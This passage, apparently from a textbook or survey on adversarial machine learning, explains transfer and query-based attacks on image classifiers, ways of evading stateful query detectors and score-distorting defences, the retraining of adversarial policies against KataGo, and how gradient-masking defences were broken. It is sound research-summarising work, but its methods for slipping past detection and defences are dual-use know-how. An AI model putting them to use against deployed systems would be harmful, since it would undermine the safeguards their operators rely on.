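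Attackers have several ways to reduce overfitting. Momentum, which AutoAttack also uses, reduces the effect of any single unusual gradient. Input variation randomly resizes and pads the image, or blends in a little of another image, before computing each gradient, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of the image. An ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once and favours changes that work on all of them.

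In *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024) show how much a second surrogate helps. They attacked standard image classifiers, choosing the wrong class in advance. With input variation, examples made on ResNet-50 fooled another network, Inception-v4, 23.3% of the time, and examples made on Inception-v3 did so 7.1% of the time. Examples made on both surrogates together succeeded 42.5% of the time, more than the two separate rates combined.

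### Disturbing the surrogate's features

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer passes on a set of numbers called features. An attacker who owns the surrogate can disturb these features while the search runs. An earlier method, Clean Feature Mixup, blends in features from other, unaltered pictures. Feature Tuning Mixup, which Liang and colleagues developed, adds a disturbance that it learns during the attack:

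$$\min_{x_{adv}}\;\max_{\Delta z}\; L\big(F(x_{adv};\Delta z),\,y_t\big)$$

Here $F$ is the surrogate, $\Delta z$ is the disturbance to its features and $y_t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants. The loss $L$ is low when the surrogate gives that class. The search adjusts the image to lower the loss and adjusts the disturbance to raise it, so the image has to produce the wrong class even when the disturbance is chosen to prevent it.

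At each step, the program makes one small update to the previous disturbance, and only in a random tenth of the eligible layers, because finding the worst disturbance afresh every time would be slow. The same pass gives the gradients for both the image and the disturbance, so an attack takes 1.54 seconds per image, compared with 1.39 for Clean Feature Mixup.

The researchers tested 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. The table gives average success rates for reaching the chosen wrong class, excluding the surrogate itself, on which nearly every attack succeeds. Transformers, in the second and fourth rows, are a family of networks built quite differently from either surrogate.

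| Surrogate | Targets | Input variation only | Clean Feature Mixup | Feature Tuning Mixup | Feature Tuning Mixup on two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Nine conventional networks | 44.0% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 77.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Five transformers | 5.7% | 21.8% | 26.7% | 29.8% |
| Inception-v3 | Nine conventional networks | 4.9% | 32.9% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| Inception-v3 | Five transformers | 0.7% | 8.9% | 11.5% | 15.3% |

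Most of the improvement comes from disturbing the surrogate's features, even without learning how to disturb them. Learning the disturbance adds about three to five points, and running the attack on two disturbed copies of the surrogate adds more but takes nearly twice as long. The choice of target affects the success rate more than any of these changes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the two-copy attack succeeded on 91.4% of images against DenseNet-121, a conventional network, but on only 6.8% against the transformer ViT. Using both surrogates, two copies and further input variation raised the rate against ViT to 27.3%, but the attack took 43 seconds per image.

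### Averaging the last steps

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, improve a finished adversarial example with a few extra steps. Their method, Averaging along Fine-tuning, estimates which features in a middle layer of the surrogate support the wrong class the attacker wants and which support the original class. It averages these estimates over copies of the image with random patches masked, which reduces the influence of the surrogate's quirks. The extra steps then strengthen the first group of features and weaken the second.

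These steps tend to circle the edge of a region where the attack works well. The program therefore takes a weighted average of the images along the path, counting each image 0.8 times as much as the one after it. The result usually lies nearer the middle of the region. Another network's loss will have a slightly different shape, and an example near the middle is more likely to still work on that network.

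The next table shows success rates for one common attack, again with a wrong class chosen in advance and a budget of 16/255.

| Surrogate | Target | Attack alone | With Averaging along Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 61.9% | 69.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 9.1% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50, lightly adversarially trained | Inception-v3 | 26.1% | 34.2% |
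| Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | 0.8% | 2.1% |

Against Inception-v3, choosing a better surrogate helped more than tuning the example. The extra tuning steps raised the attack's success rate from 9.1% to 18.7%, but switching to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 surrogate raised it to 26.1% without those steps. A surrogate with light adversarial training probably relies less on its own quirks. Against VGG-16, however, the same switch lowered the success rate without the extra steps from 61.9% to 55.9%.

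The choice of loss function also matters, as it does in white-box attacks. The attack in the table raises the raw score of the class the attacker wants, and 70.0% of its examples transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Only 44.9% transferred with cross-entropy, whose gradient fades as the surrogate becomes confident.

### Targeted and untargeted transfer

Targeted attacks are harder to transfer because two networks must make the same particular mistake, whereas an untargeted attack can cause whichever error is easiest. Suya and colleagues found that almost all untargeted transfer attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time on ordinary networks if the budget is large enough. They recommend testing on harder problems, where attacks that otherwise look equally good differ by as much as 30 percentage points.

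A smaller perturbation budget makes both untargeted and targeted attacks less successful. With a budget of 8/255 instead of 16/255, the success rate of untargeted attacks in Suya and colleagues' tests could drop below 60%. In a separate test with ten target classes, Zeng and colleagues found that the success rate of targeted attacks built on ResNet-50 fell from 78.8% to 44.8% against DenseNet-121, and from 23.2% to 2.7% against Inception-v3.

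These figures probably overstate how well an attacker would do in practice. The surrogates and targets are public networks that sort pictures into the same ImageNet classes, so they have learned from much the same data. Suya and colleagues note that attacks can succeed much less often without this overlap. The owner of a closed commercial model usually keeps its training data secret, and the attacker may not know its full list of classes.

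### Learning from the target's scores

If the target returns scores, the attacker can measure whether a change to the input helped. The attacker usually tracks the margin $J$, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The attack succeeds when $J$ falls below zero.

One approach is to estimate the gradient. The attacker draws a random direction $u$, moves the input a small distance $\mu$ along it and computes

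$$g=\frac{J(x+\mu u)-J(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

For a small $\mu$, the fraction is roughly the slope of $J$ in the direction $u$. Multiplying it by $u$ gives a vector that points uphill along that direction. A single estimate is very poor, but the average of many estimates, each using a random direction, approaches the true gradient. The attacker then takes a step as in a white-box attack and repeats.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) used 30 samples per step for one such attack, NES, on CIFAR-10. These images have 3,072 values, so an estimate from 30 random directions points only slightly towards the true gradient, with a cosine of about 0.1 between the two. The estimate is still useful because, as in the stop-sign example, a slight alignment with the gradient adds up over thousands of values.

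Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses random search, which needs no gradient. It changes the pixels inside a randomly placed square, queries the target, and keeps the change only if the margin falls. The squares get smaller as the attack goes on.

Dashtbani and colleagues ran several attacks that could change each pixel by at most 0.05 and query the model at most 10,000 times per image. The query counts are averages over the successful attempts.

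| Attack | Method | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Random search | 100%, 115 queries | 100%, 74 queries |
| SignHunter | Finds only the gradient's signs | 100%, 213 queries | 100%, 314 queries |
| Bandit | Estimates the gradient, reusing the previous estimate | 100%, 213 queries | 99.6%, 428 queries |
| NES | Estimates the gradient afresh | 99.5%, 347 queries | 99.3%, 1,406 queries |

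### When the target returns only a label

An attacker who sees only the target's label can't tell whether a small change helped, because the label usually stays the same. The attacker therefore starts from an image that the target already labels differently from the original, such as a heavily distorted copy or a picture of another class, and makes it more like the original while keeping the label wrong.

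HopSkipJumpAttack tunes an image in a loop. It first finds the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, by repeatedly halving the line between a wrongly classified image and the original. Ten queries narrow the position down to about a thousandth of the line. The attack then tries small random changes around that point. The model classifies some of the changed images wrongly and others correctly, and the average difference between the two groups shows roughly which way the boundary faces. The attack uses this direction to step further into the wrongly classified region, then searches for the boundary again and ends up closer to the original. Other attacks take a random walk along the boundary or use its geometry.

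Attacks that see only the model's chosen label need far more queries than attacks that see its scores. Dashtbani and colleagues put the number at thousands, compared with dozens for the best attacks that see scores. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded in only 20% of cases within 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores succeeded nearly every time.

A service that returns a few top scores ought to be harder to attack than one that returns every score, and easier than one that returns only the label. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to use only the top score in targeted attacks. The adapted attack beat the one existing attack of this kind, but mostly did worse than an attack that used only the label. A service may therefore look safer than it is if its owners test it only with attacks designed for the output it returns.

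### What the queries would cost

Suppose a service charges one dollar per thousand images. An attack that needs 115 queries per image then costs about 12 cents, and one that needs 10,000 costs ten dollars. Reaching the 100,000-query limit in Suya and colleagues' targeted tests would cost 100 dollars. One method for copying a whole model without any of the original data needs at least four million queries for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which would cost at least 4,000 dollars.

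Most attackers who care about a single image could afford an attack at such prices. Limits on the number of queries and the risk of arousing suspicion are bigger obstacles. Neither applies when the attacker owns a device that contains the model. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model locked inside a protected part of a chip, which hides the parameters but answers as many queries as the owner likes.

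### Combining surrogates with queries

Hybrid attacks combine surrogates with queries. Some use surrogates to choose a starting point or promising directions, then refine the example with queries. Others use queries to improve the surrogates, either by training them on the target's answers, as Biggio and colleagues did with their PDF detector, or by giving more weight to those that behave most like the target.

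An attack called ODS-RGF used four surrogates, but its designers compared it with Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues considered this unfair and built a simple hybrid that gives Square Attack the same surrogates. The hybrid first makes adversarial examples on the surrogates and tries them on the target. It then runs Square Attack only on the images whose adversarial examples failed to transfer.

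| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack without surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF with four surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with four surrogates | 100% | 117 |

Transfer accounts for almost all of the reduction in queries. About 95% of the images must have transferred at the first attempt, if the rest needed the usual 2,317 queries each. An attacker with worse surrogates would save far fewer queries.

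Suya and colleagues also object to comparing transfer attacks after an equal number of steps, since real attackers care about time and effort. In their tests, one attack did slightly worse than another after the same number of steps, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images.

### Detecting repeated queries

Most query attacks send many near-copies of the same image, and a defender can look for them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed keeping a history of past queries in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their system converts each image into a short list of numbers, measures its average distance to the 50 most similar earlier images from the same account, and bans the account if that distance is too small. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*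 (2023), the same approach works against attackers who try to copy the model, because many of them build each query by slightly altering the last one.

Attackers can avoid a ban by opening more accounts. Blacklight, a later system, therefore compares queries from all users. It rounds the pixel values, computes fingerprints of many segments of the image and rejects any query that shares too many fingerprints with an earlier one. It clears its history about once a day, and its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack.

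Chen and colleagues had already described a way to evade this kind of detection, called query blinding, in which the attacker rotates, shifts or otherwise transforms each query so that it no longer looks like the others. Blacklight withstood this because transformations strong enough to hide the similarity also spoil the information the attacker needs.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found that attackers can do better by using rejections to learn how similar queries can be before the system rejects them. For example, an attacker estimates a gradient by adding random noise to an image. The attacker first sends test queries to find how much noise avoids most rejections, then uses that amount and replaces any queries the system still rejects. The attacker chooses step sizes and the spacing of boundary searches in the same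 way. The researchers added this procedure to six attacks and tested them on four defences, including Blacklight. The best success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100%, and changing the defences did not help much.

A stricter similarity limit would catch more attacks but also reject more honest users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that successive stills from a security camera can already look like an attack. A vehicle's camera produces a similar stream. According to *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), defenders can measure this trade-off reliably only by testing against a properly adaptive attacker.

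### Distorting the scores

A service can also return misleading scores without changing the label. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, alters the scores so that, over certain ranges, the margin between the top two labels seems to grow when it is shrinking. An attacker who relies on the scores to reduce the margin gets stuck at a false minimum.

Two teams used much the same method to get past the main version of AAA. When the attack stops making progress, it starts following the margin upwards, and it reverses again when it next gets stuck. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) cut the defended model's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115.

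Both teams proposed replacements. Random Logit Scaling, by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the raw scores by a new random number $m$ at every query. This changes the ratio of any two classes' probabilities from $p_i/p_j$ to $(p_i/p_j)^m$. If a model with two classes gives one of them 75%, the service reports about 63% when $m=0.5$ and 90% when $m=2$. The winning class stays the same, but the swings hide the small effect of the attacker's last change.

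With $m$ drawn from between 0.5 and 1,000, success against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 43% for Square Attack and to below 2% for Bandit, but NES still succeeded 73% of the time. Because an attacker can choose NES, 73% is a better measure of the remaining risk than the lower figures.

Averaging also weakens the defence. When Square Attack averaged 100 queries at each step, it again succeeded 73% of the time, with about 2,000 queries per success. The defence also makes the model's confidence score less reliable for honest users. The typical gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy grew from 2.7% to 4.5%, and Dashtbani and colleagues warn that this could be harmful in medical uses that depend on the score.

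Fu and colleagues use a fixed rule instead of random numbers. Dashed Line Defense divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and each interval into narrow strips. If $a$ is the distance of the true margin from the bottom of its interval, the reported distance is

$$h\tau+(1-h)a\quad\text{or}\quad h\tau-ha$$

depending on the strip, where $h$ is a constant between 0 and 1. In the first case, the reported margin rises and falls with the true one. In the second, it moves the opposite way.

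In an example from the paper, $\tau$ is 8, $h$ is 0.3 and the strips alternate every 0.8. As the attacker's improvements to an image lower its true margin from 2.0 to 1.2 and then to 0.6, the service reports margins of 1.80, 3.24 and 2.22. The first improvement looks like a setback because the reported margin rises, although the second still looks like progress. Reversing direction doesn't help, because the attacker can't tell which kind of strip the image is in.

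Fu and colleagues report that on ImageNet their defence outperformed both AAA and a defence that adds random noise to the input, even under the strongest adaptive attacks they tried. That is encouraging, but AAA's designers had also claimed that their final version withstood adaptive attacks.

Random Logit Scaling and Dashed Line Defense both leave the label unchanged, so they do little or nothing against attacks that use only labels. They push the attacker towards a method that needs thousands of queries instead of hundreds. An adversarial example that transfers from a surrogate needs only one query, so distorting the scores or keeping a history of queries will not stop it.

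## Can an attack be retrained when the target changes?

Most of the attacks described so far start from scratch on every image. An attacker who has trained something reusable, such as a universal perturbation, a perturbation generator or a game-playing program, can resume training it when the owner updates the target. This helps if the weakness that the old attack exploited survives the update in some form.

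### Training a generator and then specialising it

A generator is a network that takes an image and returns a perturbation for it in a single pass. The attacker still needs gradients from a surrogate during training, but uses them to adjust the generator's weights and not the pixels of one image. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, trained one generator to serve many wrong classes:

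$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\Big[L\big(f(x+G_w(x,c)),\,c\big)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad\|G_w(x,c)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $w$ its weights, $f$ the surrogate and $c$ the wrong class the attacker wants. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training images and classes, and the loss $L$ is low when the surrogate outputs $c$. The generator's last step limits its output to between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by $\varepsilon$, so no pixel can change by more than the budget.

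Earlier generators of this kind received the wanted class as an index number. Fang and colleagues instead used a short description, such as "a photo of a sea lion". CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, converts the description into 512 numbers that reflect its meaning, and the generator combines these with the image. The perturbations it makes for "sea lion" contain patterns that resemble the animal. In a test on four hidden networks, replacing the index with the text only raised the average success rate from 57.4% to 59.2%. Adding layers that use the text while the generator builds the perturbation raised the rate to 65.4%.

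Further training can then specialise the generator for one class. Fang and colleagues trained it for 10 passes through the data with eight wrong classes, then fixed the description to one class and continued for five more passes. For some classes, the extra training barely raised the success rate or even lowered it. The generator was overfitting, partly because its perturbations sometimes concentrated on a few regions of the image. The researchers masked random patches of each perturbation during the extra training so that the attack could not depend on any one region.

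With masking, the average success rate over six hidden networks rose from 52.8% to 70.0% when Inception-v3 was the surrogate, and from 58.4% to 68.8% with ResNet-152. Specialising for all eight classes took 50 passes, 10 of them shared and five more for each class. Fang and colleagues say this saves more than 100 passes compared with training eight generators from scratch.

This fine-tuning changes the attacker's goal but keeps the same surrogate. To follow an updated target, the attacker would replace $f$ with a new surrogate and continue training. The generator would probably overfit in the same way, since it would again be fitted to one network over a few passes.

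An attacker without a suitable surrogate has to learn about the updated model through queries. *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this with fewer queries. They trained a network to predict gradients, using examples from attacks on several known models. They used meta-learning, which optimizes the weights to do well after a few further updates on an unfamiliar model, rather than to do well on average as in ordinary training. During the attack, the attacker uses a small number of queries to roughly measure the new target's gradient, fine-tunes the predictor on those measurements, and uses its predictions for the next steps, which require no queries. The approach should save the fewest queries when the new target behaves unlike any of the models used in training.

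### Models that share a public base

Many owners of neural networks download a public model already trained on a huge image collection, then fine-tune it on a few thousand pictures of their own. An attacker can download the same public model.

*Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this helps. The targets were ImageNet models fine-tuned to recognise 65 kinds of everyday object in artworks, clip art, product photographs or ordinary photographs. The attacker trains a generator against a public ImageNet model. If the generator's perturbation fails on the target, the attacker refines it with queries, searching over the numbers that the generator uses internally to represent the image. There are far fewer of these numbers than pixels, so the attacker learns more from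 each query.

The base model also supplies a rough gradient, but the attacker must first deal with a mismatch in the labels. The target may have a class, such as "alarm clock", that ImageNet lacks. Zhang and colleagues showed the base model pictures of alarm clocks and averaged its predictions. For artworks, the average was 54% analog clock, 14% stopwatch, 8% wall clock and smaller shares of other classes. They then searched for changes that moved the base model's prediction away from this mixture.

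The table gives the share of all test images on which an untargeted attack succeeded, with a budget of 8/255 and at most 2,100 queries. Images that the target already misclassifies do not count, so the attack's success rate cannot exceed the target's normal accuracy. "Other base" means the attacker used a ResNet-50 model although the target came from VGG-16.

| Target's pictures | Normal accuracy | Generator only, same base | Generator only, other base | With queries, same base | With queries, other base |
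|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 72.0% | 65.4% | 20.6% | 71.6%, 68 queries | 69.3%, 301 queries |
| Clip art | 76.2% | 16.0% | 8.3% | 48.8%, 1,018 queries | 45.4%, 1,157 queries |
| Product photographs | 90.7% | 85.6% | 43.0% | 89.3%, 51 queries | 87.1%, 227 queries |
| Ordinary photographs | 83.0% | 77.6% | 36.6% | 81.8%, 73 queries | 79.0%, 286 queries |

On product photographs, a generator never trained against the target made it misclassify about 94% of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly. Fine-tuning had given the target a new task and new classes, but most of the base model's weaknesses remained. Clip art, which looks least like ImageNet photographs, was much harder to attack.

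The trained generator also helped the search succeed more often with fewer queries. On artworks, the search with the generator succeeded on 71.6% of images and took 68 queries on average, while the same search directly on the pixels succeeded on 51.9% and took 989. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer ("TV"), the generator raised the success rate from 8.8% to 64.0%.

An owner who responds to an attack by fine-tuning the same base model again may therefore leave the attacker with a good starting point. But Zhang and colleagues did not test successive versions of one model. The most detailed record of what happens over several updates comes from the board game Go.

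### The first attacks on KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead through possible continuations. The search's strength depends on how many "visits", or steps of look-ahead, KataGo is allowed for each move. An opponent cannot alter KataGo's input directly, but the opponent's moves help determine which positions KataGo evaluates.

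Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to exploit KataGo. The attacking program played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, whereas Go programs like KataGo normally improve by playing against themselves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict replies, but could not read the network's parameters. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones whenever the attacker was winning often enough.

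Training the first attacker took only 20.4 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor). It won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

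The researchers trained a new attacker from scratch against the patched version. This took 2,223 GPU-days, about a hundred times as much computation as the old attacker, although the new one also had to beat opponents that use search, which the old one mostly could not. It won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond the level of the best humans, and 97% against the unpatched version. Even at ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, the unpatched version lost 72% of 50 games.

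The new method became known as the cyclic attack. The attacker leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the whole ring. A human player would capture the small group inside first. The attacking program otherwise plays so poorly that amateurs beat it.

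### Patching KataGo and retraining the attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions taken from the cyclic attack. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. The retrained attacker used a slightly different version of the ring and won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

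In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, studied two later versions of KataGo and built two defended programs of their own. The table gives the extra training that each cyclic attack needed, beyond the training already used for the attack it started from.

| Target | Starting point of the attack | Extra GPU-days | Attacker's win rate |
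|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any training on the ring | Scratch | 2,223 | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original attack | 1,155 | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | May 2023 attack | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | May 2023 attack | 293 | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Attack from round eight | 1,005 | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
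| New program with a transformer network | Original attack | 409 | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Each patch worked against the attack it was made for. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the December attack to KataGo's training, and that attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. But retraining then took less time than before and produced a stronger attacker, which was still improving when the researchers stopped. They suspect that the December attack was slow to train because it went through a long series of practice opponents and happened to settle on a narrow form of the ring. The low figure for May 2024 therefore doesn't prove that KataGo had become easier to beat, but the patches had clearly not made a new attack impractical to train.

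Tseng and colleagues also resumed training from a much earlier stage of the original attacker, before it discovered the ring. After 1,697 more GPU-days, this attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, using a different trick. It gets KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a board position stops KataGo from recapturing. KataGo's developer later found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the patch had probably not created this weakness. The trick worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

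The nine-round defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest attack and retraining the attack against the latest KataGo. The defended program soon beat each attack more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, but each new attack used another form of the ring, with a differently shaped group inside it. A person who can handle one form can handle them all, but KataGo had to learn them almost one at a time. It also lost some of its ordinary strength. The 2022 network it started from beat the final version in 66% of games.

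Changing the network's design did not remove the weakness either. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, and its developer had suggested this might be why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Without retraining, the original attack won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits, and the retrained attack won most games at a much higher search level. They also cite ResTNet, a 2024 design that combines both kinds of network, which resisted the cyclic attack better but not completely.

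### How much the starting point matters

An old attack is usually a better starting point than a new one. To test the program after its nine rounds of defence, Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers that had played no part in those rounds. One started from the finished original attack and needed 211 extra GPU-days to win 91% of games at 512 visits. The other started from the early stage without the ring and needed about 1,240 extra GPU-days to win 81%. Both then stalled, and at 4,096 visits they won only 5% and 4% of games.

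The attack retrained through all nine rounds won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, though its training against the final version of the defended program never went beyond 512 visits. Without this test, the program would have looked safe at high search levels. The researchers could not predict which attacks would carry over to deeper search. General playing strength did not help either, as an attacker that started from KataGo's own network made no progress against KataGo in 50 million training steps.

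An attack's strength also depends on the settings used to train it. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested whether settings that work well against one defence also work well against others. They used simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. Their attacker is a trained network that chooses a harmful action for the agent, then slightly alters the agent's sensor readings to make the agent take it. They trained attackers with 432 combinations of settings against agents protected by six defences. The strongest 5% of combinations, about 22 for each defence, overlapped little between defences.

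Some mismatch would arise by chance, because several combinations are nearly equal and small random differences determine which reach the top 22. Andam and colleagues also compared settings and did not transfer finished attackers between agents, so their result does not contradict the savings seen in Go. But it does mean an attacker who resumes training with the old settings may get a poor result, and a defender who tests a patch this way may wrongly conclude that it works.

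The choice of attack method can also make an agent look more robust than it is. One defended walking agent scored 5,781 points without interference. The strongest of 600 attackers of one type reduced its score only to 4,701, while the strongest attacker of another type reduced it to 1,624. A thorough search may still be feasible. In a separate test with one type of attack, 56 randomly chosen combinations came close to the strongest result of a full search, but none beat it.

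### What a patch costs the attacker

Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to train KataGo and 5,114 to retrain the attacks, about 18 times as much. Patching a known attack therefore takes little computing, and finding a way around the patch takes far more. But the comparison understates the defender's work, because anyone who wants to close a weakness before an outsider finds it must also search for attacks. That search accounted for most of the extra computing in the defended program.

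The attack also costs little in absolute terms. If a V100 costs one dollar an hour, the 293 GPU-days needed to beat the May 2024 version cost about 7,000 dollars. The attack used 0.7% as much computing as went into KataGo, or 9% counting the earlier attacks it built on. A human expert who studied the attacker's games used the original ring, without any computing, to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. People have since beaten later versions with the newer forms.

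Old attacks remain somewhat useful after a patch. In the nine-round experiment, the later attacks also beat earlier versions of KataGo, so an attack retrained for the newest release may work on every copy that has missed an update.

These figures for retraining effort come mostly from single training runs, and runs that looked alike sometimes ended very differently. The attackers could also query a copy of KataGo's network without limit, which the owner of a closed system would not allow. However, Go restricts attackers to legal moves, which gives the defender an advantage that roads and hospitals lack. For image models, Zhang and colleagues show that weaknesses pass from a public base model to models derived from it, but not how much effort it takes to keep an attack working through a series of security updates to one product. A manufacturer that relies on patching would have to measure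 that effort on its own system by having a team retrain the old attack against each new version.

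## Do defences survive attacks tuned to them?

Each patch to KataGo stopped the attack it was made for, but not an attack retrained against the patched version. Defences for image classifiers have had a similar record since 2015.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation means training one network on another's outputs, usually to copy a large network into a smaller one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues turned it into a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Their version uses a "temperature" $T$, a number that divides the raw scores $Z$ before softmax turns them into probabilities:

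$$p_i=\frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}$$

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and has it label the training images with probabilities. This network might label a digit as 80% "7" and 20% "1". The defender then trains a second network on these labels at the same temperature. After training, the second network runs at a temperature of 1.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that attackers need large gradients, since these show where a small change to the image has a large effect on the output. Distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. Their test attack changed pixels until the network gave a chosen wrong answer. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that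 the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They found that the gradients had shrunk for a reason unrelated to robustness. A network trained at a temperature of 100 has its raw scores divided by 100 during training, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger. In use, the scores are no longer divided, so a correct class that would normally lead by 10 leads by 1,000, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero.

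Carlini and Wagner's attack divides the scores by 100 again before it computes the gradient. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one. They also corrected a weakness in the original attack, which measured effects on the raw scores and gave equal weight to changes of equal size. Raising a very unlikely class's score from −100 to −90 barely affects the probabilities, while lowering the leading class's score from 10 to 0 can change the answer.

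After Carlini and Wagner also changed the rule for choosing pixels, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and altered fewer than 5% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time. The defence clearly gave no protection, though this doesn't mean that distillation made the network weaker, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks. Their better-known attack, which searches for the smallest change, later succeeded on 100% of images against both kinds of network.

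### Gradient masking

Distillation is a form of gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for gradient masking in nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine methods relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

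Some defences process the image in a way that has no usable slope. Rounding every pixel to one of a few brightness levels is an example, because a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value. Athalye and colleagues' solution is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence to get the output, but replaces the awkward step with a smooth stand-in when it computes the gradient. If the step $g$ returns an image close to the one it received, the attack can simply pretend that $g$ changes nothing:

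$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors matter little over a long search. The attack has to use the stand-in only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack became much weaker or failed.

Other defences add randomness, for instance by resizing and padding the image differently each time. A gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. The attacker can average over many draws of the transformation $t$, a method called expectation over transformation:

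$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The designers of the resizing defence dismissed an attack over many random draws as "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack left 32.8% of images correctly classified. With an attack over many draws, Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Against another defence, which randomly switches off parts of the network, ten draws per step were enough for the attack to succeed.

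A third group of defences puts the image through many rounds of computation, which makes the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control on the way back. PixelDefend, for example, uses an image generator to repair the input before classifying it. Its designers thought that attacking the whole system would be too difficult and require too much computation, but BPDA, which avoids the long calculation, reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, which uses a different generator, partly withstood the attack, which succeeded only 45% of the time.

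Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

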